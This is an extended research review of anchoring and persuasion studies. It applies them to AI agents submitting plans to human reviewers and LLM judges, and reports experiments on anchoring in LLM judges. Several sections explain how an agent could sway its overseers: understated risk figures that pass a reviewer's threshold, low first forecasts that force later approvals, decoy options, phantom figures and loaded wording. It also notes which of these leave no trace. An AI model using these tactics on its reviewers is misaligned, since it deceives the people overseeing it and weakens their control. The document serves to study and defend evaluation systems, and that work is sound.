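Judges normally hear the defence as well. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file in which the prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months and the defence for 27 or 75. Both demands influenced the sentences, regardless of which side spoke first. The results best fit a pattern in which some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. Imhoff and Nickolaus add that following a demand may be a rational use of evidence, so their experiment cannot show how much of the influence was a mistake.

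If order does not matter, a proposer gains nothing merely by speaking first. But the experimenters had written the defence's figures in advance, so the prosecution could not influence them. In experiments that Englich reviews, defence lawyers who chose their own figure after hearing the prosecution moved it toward the prosecutor's demand and seemed unaware of doing so. In Germany the defence speaks last, which is meant to protect the accused, but Englich suggests that defendants might be better off if their lawyers spoke first. A second reviewer who has read the proposer's figure is in the same position as these lawyers, so their "independent" number will probably be too close to it.

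### How much can a proposer ask for?

Civil damages are the best test of how large a request can be before it loses credibility. Pain has no obvious price, and plaintiffs can name almost any sum. In 1996 Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein asked undergraduates to act as jurors and varied the amount the plaintiff requested. They concluded that the more you ask for, the more you get. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate that the three larger requests produced awards 1.23, 1.94 and 2.47 standard deviations above those for the smallest request, with the largest request producing the largest increase. Their tables list only 11 to 14 participants for each comparison, so the exact values are unreliable.

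Chapman and Bornstein also found that a larger request did not make participants think the plaintiff had suffered more. If participants had treated the request as information about the harm, their view of the harm should have changed along with the award. But the request did affect how likely they thought it was that the defendant had caused the injury. The figure a proposer names may therefore influence whether the evaluator approves anything, as well as how much.

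Trial lawyers disagree about whether a plaintiff can ask for too much. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) describes the view that a demand must pass the "straight-face" test, because an outlandish one destroys the plaintiff's credibility and may lose the case outright. In the paper's simulated trials, however, larger demands led to larger awards, by 1.71 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.19 in another. Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler did find a limit, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*. Their mock jurors awarded least when the plaintiff asked for $1.5 million and more when the request was $15 million, but they reacted badly to $25 million, which they saw as overreaching.

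The pooled results weakly suggest that very high anchors work less well than medium-sized ones. In studies with an unanchored control group, medium-sized anchors had an average effect of 0.59 and very high ones only 0.19. In studies comparing high anchors with low ones, the figures were 1.00 and 0.77. Neither difference is statistically significant, and few experiments used very high anchors. The model's humped curve is therefore plausible, but nobody could locate its peak from these studies. A proposer that can make many requests to the same evaluator could find the peak by trial and error.

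### The legal evidence as a whole

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom had legal training. An anchor shifted decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations compared with no anchor, and a high anchor produced decisions 0.91 standard deviations above a low one. Publication bias probably inflates both numbers. A correction that fills in the small or negative results that seem to be missing reduced them to 0.40 and 0.62.

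The difference in effect between high and low anchors is broadly similar in size to the advantage of ambitious over moderate first offers in negotiation. The comparison is crude because experimenters in each field chose how far apart to set the figures. Still, anchoring clearly works even when the evaluator is not an opponent with something to lose.

The source of the number seems to matter. The averages below come from studies that included a group without an anchor.

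| Source of the anchor | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's request | 18 | 0.82 | 0.48 to 1.16 |
| Legal cap on damages | 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 to 1.87 |
| Prosecutor's demand | 9 | 0.51 | −1.64 to 2.65 |
| Defendant's counteroffer | 4 | 0.24 | −0.30 to 0.79 |
| Other | 20 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.58 |

A budget ceiling meant to control a proposer could instead raise the amount approved. Legislators introduce caps to limit damages, but Englich describes experiments in which the cap became an anchor and raised the awards. A rule that no experiment may use more than 2,000 hours could likewise make a request for 1,000 look modest. Restricting the range of possible answers did not reliably reduce anchoring either. The effect was larger on restricted scales than on open ones in studies with a control group, but smaller in studies without one.

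The plaintiff's request had a much stronger effect than the defendant's reply, which suggests that an evaluator can't count on a second party to cancel out the first party's anchor. The estimate for prosecutors is too uncertain to rank because its nine effects come from very few separate studies.

The informativeness of the anchor made surprisingly little difference. Numbers that should have had no bearing on the case, such as awards in unrelated cases, had an average effect of 0.52, compared with 0.59 for numbers that jurors or judges had good reason to use, such as awards in similar cases. If people had given each number the weight it deserved, the first effect should have been close to zero. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by contrast, found weaker effects for less informative numbers across psychology as a whole. One possible reason for the difference is that any number mentioned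 in a courtroom seems more authoritative, and the same might be true of numbers on an official approval form.

### Auditors and the value of experience

Auditing also resembles the review of an AI system's work, because the proposer hands over a conclusion along with the evidence. American law requires the managers of public companies to assess their own internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. An outside auditor then checks that assessment. *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) examines ways to keep management's classification of a problem from influencing auditors who already know it. The anchor here is a category rather than a number, so the weighted average applies only loosely. A coding agent that labels its own database change "low risk" puts its reviewer in a similar situation.

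Experience may protect auditors. In another experiment, audit seniors received management's assessment of internal controls, which was more favourable than an objective benchmark. Those new to the rank gave more favourable assessments themselves, while those with more experience at that rank did not. The researchers concluded that auditors gradually learn to recognise when management is trying to persuade them.

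Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling more certain of their sentences. In the pooled legal studies, people with legal training were slightly less affected than others (0.49 compared with 0.64), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This is probably because the two professions learn different things from practice. Auditors know that managers want a good result, and sometimes find out later that the accounts were wrong. Judges never learn the correct sentence for a shoplifter, because there isn't one. If this is right, engineers who approve hundreds of an agent's requests will become harder to anchor only if they also find out how many hours the jobs needed. Otherwise, practice may just make them more confident.

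### Peer reviewers and their own first scores

A randomised trial of scientific peer review found no significant anchoring. Authors often complain that reviewers barely change their scores after reading a rebuttal, and one explanation is that reviewers anchor on their initial scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* with 108 computer scientists, mostly doctoral students. Each reviewed the same invented paper during a half-hour video call.

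The control group saw the main result as an animated chart, in which the software raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group's animation was stuck on its first frame, which showed a rise to only 2.23. After these reviewers scored the paper, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores. This explanation gave reviewers no reason to punish the authors for a mistake, and after the reload both groups had seen the same paper.

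The frozen chart lowered reviewers' first scores. They gave the paper 5.52 out of 10 overall, compared with 6.04 in the control group, and 1.91 out of 4 for the quality of its evidence, compared with 2.35. The difference in overall scores narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. After revising, they gave 5.91 and 2.39. Neither revised score differed significantly from the control group's, even though only 15 of the 54 reviewers had changed their overall score.

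The weighted-average model can also describe this result, with the reviewer's first score as the anchor and the control group's score as the reviewer's own estimate. The revised overall scores were about a quarter of the way from the control group's score to the first scores, which implies a weight of 0.25 on the anchor. The revised scores for evidence went slightly past the control group's, so the weight there was about zero. Liu and colleagues caution that scores varied more than they had expected and that the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. Its results are compatible both with no anchoring and with a weight close to the 0.31 implied by the judges' sentences.

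No proposer supplied a figure in this trial, so it provides little evidence about whether an author could anchor a reviewer by claiming an impressive result. It is more relevant to resubmission. If a proposer's first plan scores badly because of a clear and fixable fault, the evaluator may judge the corrected plan almost independently of the first score, at least if the fault does not look like the proposer's own doing.

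Reviewers who felt unsure may be an exception. Among those who reported low confidence, the revised overall score averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for low-confidence reviewers in the control group. With only 13 reviewers in each group, the difference could be chance, but it would fit with anchoring mainly affecting people who don't know the answer. Figures from other people may also have more influence than a reviewer's own earlier score. In a 2019 experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers whom the experimenters had invented.

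## What forms can an anchor take inside a proposal?

In the sentencing and damages experiments, the anchor was a single figure that somebody demanded. In a written plan, the proposer can also mention an amount and then withdraw it, give a figure to the last digit, place the preferred option beside a worse one, or describe a result as a gain or a loss.

A high anchor on the amount requested, like the request for 1,000 hours, raises what the evaluator grants, but an anchor can also be a low estimate of cost or risk that makes a plan look acceptable. Suppose a reviewer thinks a database change has a 5% chance of losing data and would refuse anything above 4%. The agent's plan puts the risk at 0.5%. If the reviewer gives that figure a weight of 0.4, their estimate falls to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2%. This is below the 4% limit, so the reviewer approves the change without having to believe the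 agent's figure.

### Retreating from a large request

The model in the computing example asked for 1,000 hours and then offered to accept 600. Psychologists call this tactic door-in-the-face. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues had assistants ask students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Some students had first refused a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Half of them then agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 17% of the students who were asked only about the trip.

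A third group heard about both favours and could agree to either, and 25% chose the trip. With 24 students in each group, the gap between 17% and 25% is two people. Just hearing the large request did little, so anchoring can't explain most of the effect. Cialdini attributed it to reciprocity, in which the person asking seems to make a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

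Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. They approached 410 people on the Cologne campus, according to their account for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. People who had turned down the extreme request agreed more often than people who had first heard another small request, so being asked twice does not explain the result.

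*‘Door-in-the-face’ strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (Donovan, 2012) describes a meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and two colleagues covering the tactic's first 35 years. The tactic gets people to agree to a request but has little effect on whether they follow through (a correlation of 0.126, which was not statistically significant). This is a serious limit for a charity collecting donations, but it doesn't protect a reviewer, because an agent with permission to change a database can act as soon as the reviewer approves.

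In a review system, an agent might request administrator rights over a whole production database and, after a refusal, ask for permission to edit one table. A reviewer who has just said no may feel they have already been strict. All of these experiments involved people, usually answering someone face to face, so they can't show whether a language model would reciprocate a concession. An evaluator with no record of the first request couldn't do so, because it wouldn't know that the second request was a concession.

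### Mentioning a figure and withdrawing it

A proposer can also make the concession without waiting for a refusal. Bhatia and Gunia (2018), in *I was going to offer $10,000 but…*, studied sellers who say things like "I was going to ask for $10,000, but I can offer $8,000." They call the withdrawn figure a phantom anchor. Across five studies, negotiators who used one received better counteroffers and reached better agreements than negotiators who made the same real offer without it. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that 50 salespeople estimated using the tactic about a third of the time.

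A withdrawn number still influences people because they find it hard to ignore something they have just heard. Bhatia and Gunia cite a 1997 experiment in which negotiators learned how much the other side might pay, then that the figure was a misunderstanding caused by a translator who was hard to follow. The figure still shifted their opening offers, targets and limits.

In the computing example, a withdrawn figure of 1,000 hours would need a weight of one third to raise the reviewer's judgment from 400 hours to 600, which would make the request for 600 look exactly fair. That weight is close to the 0.31 estimated from the German judges, but they were responding to a demand that still stood. A withdrawn figure may well carry less weight, although the request for 600 hours would also act as an anchor.

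However, recipients found negotiators who used phantom anchors more manipulative. An outside standard reduces this suspicion. The Program on Negotiation's *Using the Anchoring Heuristic to Make Impactful First Offers* describes an experiment in which participants imagined applying for a job and learned that similar jobs paid about $55,000. Some then heard "We were planning on offering you $55,000, but we can do $60,000", while others heard only the $60,000 offer. The phantom anchor worked as well as before and seemed less manipulative.

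A plan could contain the sentence "We first budgeted 1,000 hours, but after optimising the code we need only 600." Honest engineers write such sentences too, and many design documents have a section for rejected options, so a reviewer would have less reason to be suspicious than someone buying a used car. The evidence again comes from people.

### Precise figures

A request for 987 hours may be harder to cut than a request for 1,000. Mason, Lee and colleagues, in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, asked 280 people to imagine bargaining with a jeweller. Those who heard a price of $20 made counteroffers that differed from it by $9.54 on average, compared with $8.17 for those who heard $19 or $21. A later experiment in the same paper suggested that this happened because people assumed a negotiator who gave a precise figure knew more about the item's value.

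The assumption is usually reasonable, because people tend to speak only as precisely as their knowledge allows. Mason and colleagues found no offers that specified an amount to the dollar among 356 opening offers that managers and business students had made in class. A language model can write 612.4 hours as easily as 600, whether or not it has calculated anything, so the assumption is much less safe when a model produced the number.

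The benefit of precise offers in real bargaining is less clear than the main result. In a live experiment on the sale of a car, sellers moved $4,235 away from round offers but only $3,197 away from precise ones. However, the buyers told to make precise offers also opened higher, at $10,679 instead of $10,055. They paid $12,932 on average, compared with $13,022 for the others, and that $90 difference could easily be due to chance.

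Precision can also backfire. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, showed a house listing to 223 German estate agents and 230 people outside the trade. The asking price was always close to €980,000, but it ranged from that round figure to prices such as €978,781.63. Everyone then stated the most they would pay. The fitted curves imply the following averages:

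| Precise digits in the asking price | Amateurs would pay | Estate agents would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 5 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 8 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

Amateurs took every extra digit as a sign that the seller was competent. Estate agents did so only up to about five digits, after which the seller began to look incompetent. The difference in shape between the two groups' curves was only marginally significant in this experiment, but four more experiments in other trades found the same pattern. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019), a preregistered experiment with 400 estate agents, also replicated it. Too much precision backfired whether the agents were pricing a house or a motor yacht, which suggests that negotiating experience matters more than knowledge of the goods.

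Lee, Loschelder and colleagues (2018), in *Too precise to pursue*, found that very precise prices also make a seller seem inflexible and discourage people from starting to negotiate. A reviewer whose job is to answer every request can't choose not to engage.

The experts' resistance may not carry over to engineers reviewing an agent's plans. Loschelder and colleagues found that precision stopped backfiring when sellers justified it in a way that made them look competent. A plan normally includes reasons, and engineers expect software to produce long decimals. "612.4 hours, from 40 runs of 15.31 hours each" looks like a measurement, but the agent could have invented the 15.31.

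### Ranges

Daniel Ames and Malia Mason set out to confirm negotiation teachers' long-standing advice against offering a range and found that it was at least partly wrong. Teachers had reasoned that the other side would hear only the end it liked. Columbia Business School's *To Anchor a Negotiation, Two Points May Be Better Than One* (2015) describes the research.

A job candidate who would otherwise ask for $60,000 can instead ask for a range. Across five studies, ranges that extended upward from the original figure, such as $60,000 to $65,000, produced better settlements than single figures. Ranges that extended downward, such as $55,000 to $60,000, often lost the candidate money, yet a third of people gave this kind when asked for a range. Ranges that straddled the figure made a good impression.

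Ames and Mason offer two explanations. Recipients treated both ends of the range as clues to the lowest offer the candidate would accept, and they also felt that a counteroffer far below the range would be rude. The effect has limits, because candidates lose credibility if their range is very wide or starts too high.

In their last study, asking for a single higher figure did not lead to a better deal, and it nearly doubled the rate of failed negotiations. This conflicts with the much larger body of evidence that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, in which ambitious single offers raised the price when the parties reached a deal. One study is not enough to show that ranges are better in general.

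A model that needs 600 hours could ask for "600 to 750 hours, depending on convergence." Reviewers would normally welcome this, since a range is the honest way to express uncertainty. Politeness should matter less when the request comes from software, so any effect would come mainly from the upper figure raising the number reviewers consider reasonable. The studies of range requests tested only people.

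### Padding the menu with a poor option

Some proposals offer the evaluator a choice. If the proposer writes all the options, it can add one that nobody is likely to choose but that makes its favourite look better. Suppose the model wants the reviewer to choose plan A:

| Plan | Computing hours | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 90% |
| B | 400 | 70% |
| C | 650 | 80% |

Plan C costs more than A and completes fewer tests, so there is no reason to pick it. But it does complete more tests than B. Joel Huber and colleagues showed in 1982 that adding such a decoy can shift choices toward the option that is better than it on both measures, in this case A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

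*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gives one mathematical account of how this could work. If people judge options by their rank on each attribute, adding C changes the ranks of A and B even though the plans themselves stay the same. Plan A was the more expensive of two and is now in the middle on cost, while Plan B was second on tests and is now third.

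The best-known demonstration of a decoy option comes from Dan Ariely, who offered 100 students subscriptions to *The Economist*. When the choices were online access for $59 or print and online access for $125, 32 chose the more expensive one. When Ariely added a print-only subscription for $125, nobody took it, but 84 chose print and online together. In 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options instead of reading numbers. Proposals usually present options as numbers in a table, so a decoy could still influence an evaluator.

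The decoy can work even when it can't be chosen. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) reviews experiments in which an unavailable, inferior option increased the share of people who chose the option that beat it. A proposer could therefore list plan C under "options considered and rejected", where it would look like evidence of thoroughness.

Results for language models are mixed. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, cite a 2025 study by Kevin Bösch in which decoys influenced agents that operate websites. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found no attraction effect in a preregistered test of Jev, a model that chooses among options its user supplies. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer made Jev more likely to choose the right one, raising the odds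 by about 10%, which would turn a 50% chance into 52%.

The added option had taken support from the one it resembled. A proposer facing such an evaluator would therefore benefit from adding near-copies of the plan it wants to defeat. Exact copies had the largest effect, and adding one changed Jev's top choice in 31% of contested cases. However, the test is weak evidence about menus of plans, because it used labels for classifying text and none of the added labels was worse than another on every count, the way plan C is.

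Other features of a menu can influence models. Halimeh and colleagues had agents running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make 21,600 choices in a simulated grocery shop. Both a preselected product and a message about what other shoppers chose shifted the agents' choices. A proposal could do the same by marking one plan as the default or saying that most teams approve it.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products. A nudge raised a product's chance of selection by 25 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-5, while the effects on o3 and Llama 4 Maverick were small enough to be due to chance. Having the best customer rating added 74 to 98 points. Coming first in the list made a product less likely to be chosen, so a proposer can't assume that models favour whatever they read first. These six models are now old,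 and choosing a product for a user is different from reviewing a plan.

### Gains, losses and other wording

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved cut support for the certain programme from 72% to 22%. They attributed the drop to people's tendency to avoid risks when they expect gains and take risks to escape losses.

A proposer with a risky plan should therefore describe the fallback as a certain loss. "Without this migration we will lose three weeks of work" encourages the reviewer to gamble. A proposer with a cautious plan would describe the same three weeks as already secured. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (Majer and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar explanation for why offers work better than requests in negotiation. An offer emphasises what the other side will gain, while a request emphasises what it will lose.

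Language models are also sensitive to wording, although much of the evidence concerns changes other than framing outcomes as gains or losses. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several models and to people. Unlike the people, most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of yes and no could reverse their advice. If an LLM judge also leaned toward "no", a proposer might do better to end with "Is there any reason to block this?" than with "Do you approve?"

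Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models did not hold up. A proposer can easily influence a model this sensitive, but will struggle to push it in a chosen direction without testing many versions.

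*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model it tested was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure rather than practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, and mentioning a gift card instead of a current account had the smallest. Some of this shift is reasonable. Someone buying chocolate as a treat probably does want the better one, so the word "treat" gives the model useful information. The gift card effect is harder to justify, because money on a gift card buys the same things as money in an account.

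### Setting the cost low

Low forecasts are the form of anchor with the best evidence from real approval decisions. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine out of ten projects cost more than forecast, and actual costs across all 258 were 28% above forecast on average. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest errors would run both too high and too low and would shrink as forecasters learned, and concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to win approval.

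Two other explanations could account for some of the pattern. Planners may be sincerely optimistic, as Tversky and Kahneman's work on chains of likely steps would suggest. The other explanation is selection, which Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau described in 2013. Even if forecasts are right on average, governments tend to approve the projects that look cheap, and those include many whose forecasts happened to be too low. An evaluator that picks the cheapest of ten AI-written plans should therefore expect it to run over budget even if all ten proposers were honest.

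A low forecast is often false, whereas the earlier tactics can all work with true statements. But a reviewer who suspects the figure may still not correct for it fully, and a truthful proposer can quote its best case. The forecast then gets the work started, which changes the next decision. Salespeople exploit this with the low-ball technique, getting agreement before revealing the full cost. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, people who have taken a position feel pressure to remain consistent with it. In a 1978 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 31% of students agreed to take part in a study when they knew from the start that it began at 7 a.m. When they learned the time only after saying yes, 56% still agreed.

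An agent can gain from this even if its evaluator feels no such pressure. Suppose the agent forecasts 200 hours for a database migration and reports after 180 that it needs 200 more. Refusing now would leave the database half migrated, which is worse than never having started. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a worse fallback makes a rational evaluator willing to accept more, so the low first forecast gives the agent agenda power when it makes the second request.

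Low forecasts are easier to catch afterwards than padded requests. An overrun appears in the accounts, whereas a model that needed 400 hours and received 600 can use up the extra 200 without causing one. Low estimates of risk are the hardest to check. If an agent puts the chance of data loss at 0.5% when it is really 5%, about 19 out of 20 such changes will still lose no data.

### Which forms leave a trace

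A reviewer who wants to catch these tactics can find some of them by reading the proposal. The others require information from elsewhere.

| Form | Evidence described above | Trace in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat from a large request | People | None in the final version; the refused request is in the history |
| Phantom anchor | People | The withdrawn figure |
| Precise figure | People | The digits, but not whether a calculation produced them |
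| Range | People | Both ends, but not the figure the proposer had in mind |
| Poor option or near-copy | People and language models | The added option |
| Gain or loss wording | People; other changes of wording in language models | The wording, but not the description left out |
| Low forecast | Projects planned by people | None |

Poor options are the easiest to detect, because a simple program can flag any plan that is worse than another on every listed attribute. The same program can also delete withdrawn figures before the reviewer sees them. Loaded wording takes more work to detect, since someone has to write the opposite description and check whether the decision changes. A score from an earlier review is also visible, and it could anchor an LLM judge.

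A reviewer can't infer intent from any of these traces. An honest engineer may mention a rejected budget, give a range or list a poor option for completeness, so a rule that penalized these features would also penalize careful writers. A proposer that learned to avoid them could still ask for too much or forecast too little, because a padded figure of 1,000 looks the same as one given in good faith. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs evidence the proposer did not write, such as the records of earlier jobs.

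## Are language-model evaluators anchored?

Most of the experiments so far tested people. Many AI systems instead use an LLM judge as the evaluator, which is a large language model that scores or accepts the work of another model or person. An LLM judge has no money at stake, but it reads everything in its prompt, which often includes scores, labels and comments from earlier rounds of review.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether an earlier score changes a judge's rating of the same work. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, with instructions to be competent but not exceptional. Eight other models then rated each text from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

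### A low earlier score

The judges rated every text under three conditions. In the baseline condition, a judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the revision condition, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the anchored condition, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score. That score was a random number below 3.99, because the researchers assumed a workflow where only rejected work is reviewed again. The text never changed, so a judge that assessed it independently would have given the same average rating in all three conditions.

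Each judge rated each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempted ratings, 185,271 produced a usable score. The repetition makes the averages precise, but 20 texts is a small sample. The intervals below show how much the results depend on the choice of texts.

| Judge | Change in rating, anchored minus baseline | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
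|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

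Ratings fell in seven of the eight models, although the drop was tiny in two of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell the most, and its acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points. The effect on decisions depends on how many texts have ratings near the threshold. Qwen's ratings fell slightly less than DeepSeek's, for instance, but its acceptance rate fell twice as much.

The prior scores averaged about 2. If a text would otherwise have scored about 4, Claude's drop implies a weight on the anchor of roughly 0.35, and GPT-4.1's drop implies a weight of 0.2. The estimate for German judges was 0.31. The models' weights are probably too high, because some of the drop came from calling the text a revision.

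Code reviews were the least affected, with an average drop of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. Factual answers showed the largest drop even though they can be checked, so these results don't show that judges resist anchors when they can check the work. With five texts in each category, the ranking may not hold for other texts.

The judges did not know that the prior scores were random. A revision of a poor draft is probably worse than the average text, so a judge could reasonably be a little stricter with it. But the judge could also read the whole text, so the score of an earlier draft should add little information.

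Newer models have since replaced all eight judges. The results are a poor guide to how the newer models would behave, because susceptibility did not follow size or capability. In the Llama family, the smallest model shifted clearly and the other two hardly moved.

### Does the size of the score matter?

If a judge averages its own estimate with the anchor, a prior score of 1 should lower its rating more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing. The average rating was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score.

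GPT-4.1's next-token probabilities are also available, so the researchers could look at the probability of each first digit of the rating. Adding a prior score cut the probability of a 5 from 93% to almost zero and raised the probability of a 4 from 7% to almost 100%. The effect was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9, so the researchers call the pattern threshold-like.

A proposer facing such a judge would have little to gain from choosing its number carefully. However, the pattern was not general. Llama 3.2 3B showed it only in part, and the two larger Llama models barely shifted. GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary about relativity, where each extra point of prior score raised its rating by 0.27. With that weight, the weighted-average model predicts an average drop of 0.47 on that text, close to the actual drop of 0.43. GPT-4.1 therefore reacted as if it were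 averaging in the prior score on this text, although it had treated the score more like a switch on another.

The anchored prompt also contained an attempt number, but the revision prompt did not, so the score may not be the only cause of the extra drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would need a prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

### Wrong labels on real messages

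The same researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had matched their labels about half the time.

The classifier had mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. Calling the task a re-evaluation without giving the label made almost no difference (23.0%).

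The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the suggested label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without a suggestion.

Many of these wrong labels were flattering. The correct label for all 219 messages was either drifting or prohibited. If drifting is the milder offence, every wrong label on a prohibited message was too lenient, as were about half of those on drifting messages, so roughly three quarters of the suggestions favoured the sender. Kapetanovic and colleagues do not report results for lenient and harsh suggestions separately, so their results are only indirect evidence that a flattering label works.

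### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions, again with GPT-4.1. In one, they told the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested the effect on ratings with the relativity summary and the effect on labels with the 219 messages.

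| Instruction | Drop in rating | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct labels switched to the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −7.8 | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.63 | −5.5 | 13.4% |
| Warning | 0.46 | 0.0 | 4.3% |

The warning prevented anchoring in the labels but not in the ratings. It raised the anchored rating from 3.82 to 4.04, just enough for acceptance, so a careless tester could easily have missed the remaining anchoring. But it also raised the rating without a prior score, from 4.25 to 4.50, so the gap stayed about the same. The size of the prior score no longer affected the rating, but including one still lowered it.

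Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in ratings by nearly half, but its effect on the 219 labels was too uncertain to draw a conclusion. It also helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's 222 errors. Corrections rose from 21.6% to 36.9% when GPT-4.1 saw no earlier label, and from 11.3% to 22.5% when it saw the wrong one. Even with reasoning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer errors when it saw the wrong label than when it saw none.

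These tests used one model, one summary and one set of messages, so they cannot show whether either instruction works in general. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before every answer, also gave lower ratings in the main experiment. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

### Numbers that have nothing to do with the work

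An earlier score looks like evidence, but Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, also tested numbers that plainly were not. They wrote 100 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. For 60, a model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, then estimated the answer. For the other 40, the prompt only included an unrelated number, such as a slot machine's result of 114.

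They measured the strength of the effect in the first group with an anchor index:

index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

This is the same calculation that gave a weight of 0.31 for the German judges, except that it ignores the direction of the shift. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The 11 models ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, and five of them, including GPT-4o, fell below the human range.

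Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored when the shift passed thresholds for both size and significance. By this measure, between 22% and 61% of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest rates. Unrelated numbers anchored Qwen3 on 5% of questions and Llama 3.2 1B on 68%. All 11 models are now old, and the small ones would make poor evaluators.

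Llama 3.1 8B was the only judge whose ratings did not clearly fall in the experiment with prior scores, but it was anchored on 35% of these questions. This suggests that resistance to anchoring in one task is weak evidence of resistance in another, so a developer would have to test a judge on the kind of proposal it will review.

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the anchor acts. They corrupted the input to Llama 3.1 8B, then restored its internal state one layer and one word at a time to see which restorations brought back the original answer. The words of the anchor mattered only in the earlier of the 32 layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. This suggests that the model picks up the anchor early, while it is still combining words into meanings. But the test used only ten questions and one small model.

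An effect that begins in the early layers can still be hard to remove. Telling the model to think carefully did not reduce the share of anchored questions in either model tested. Having it set its own standard before answering reduced the share from 35% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B but had no overall effect in Qwen2.5 7B.

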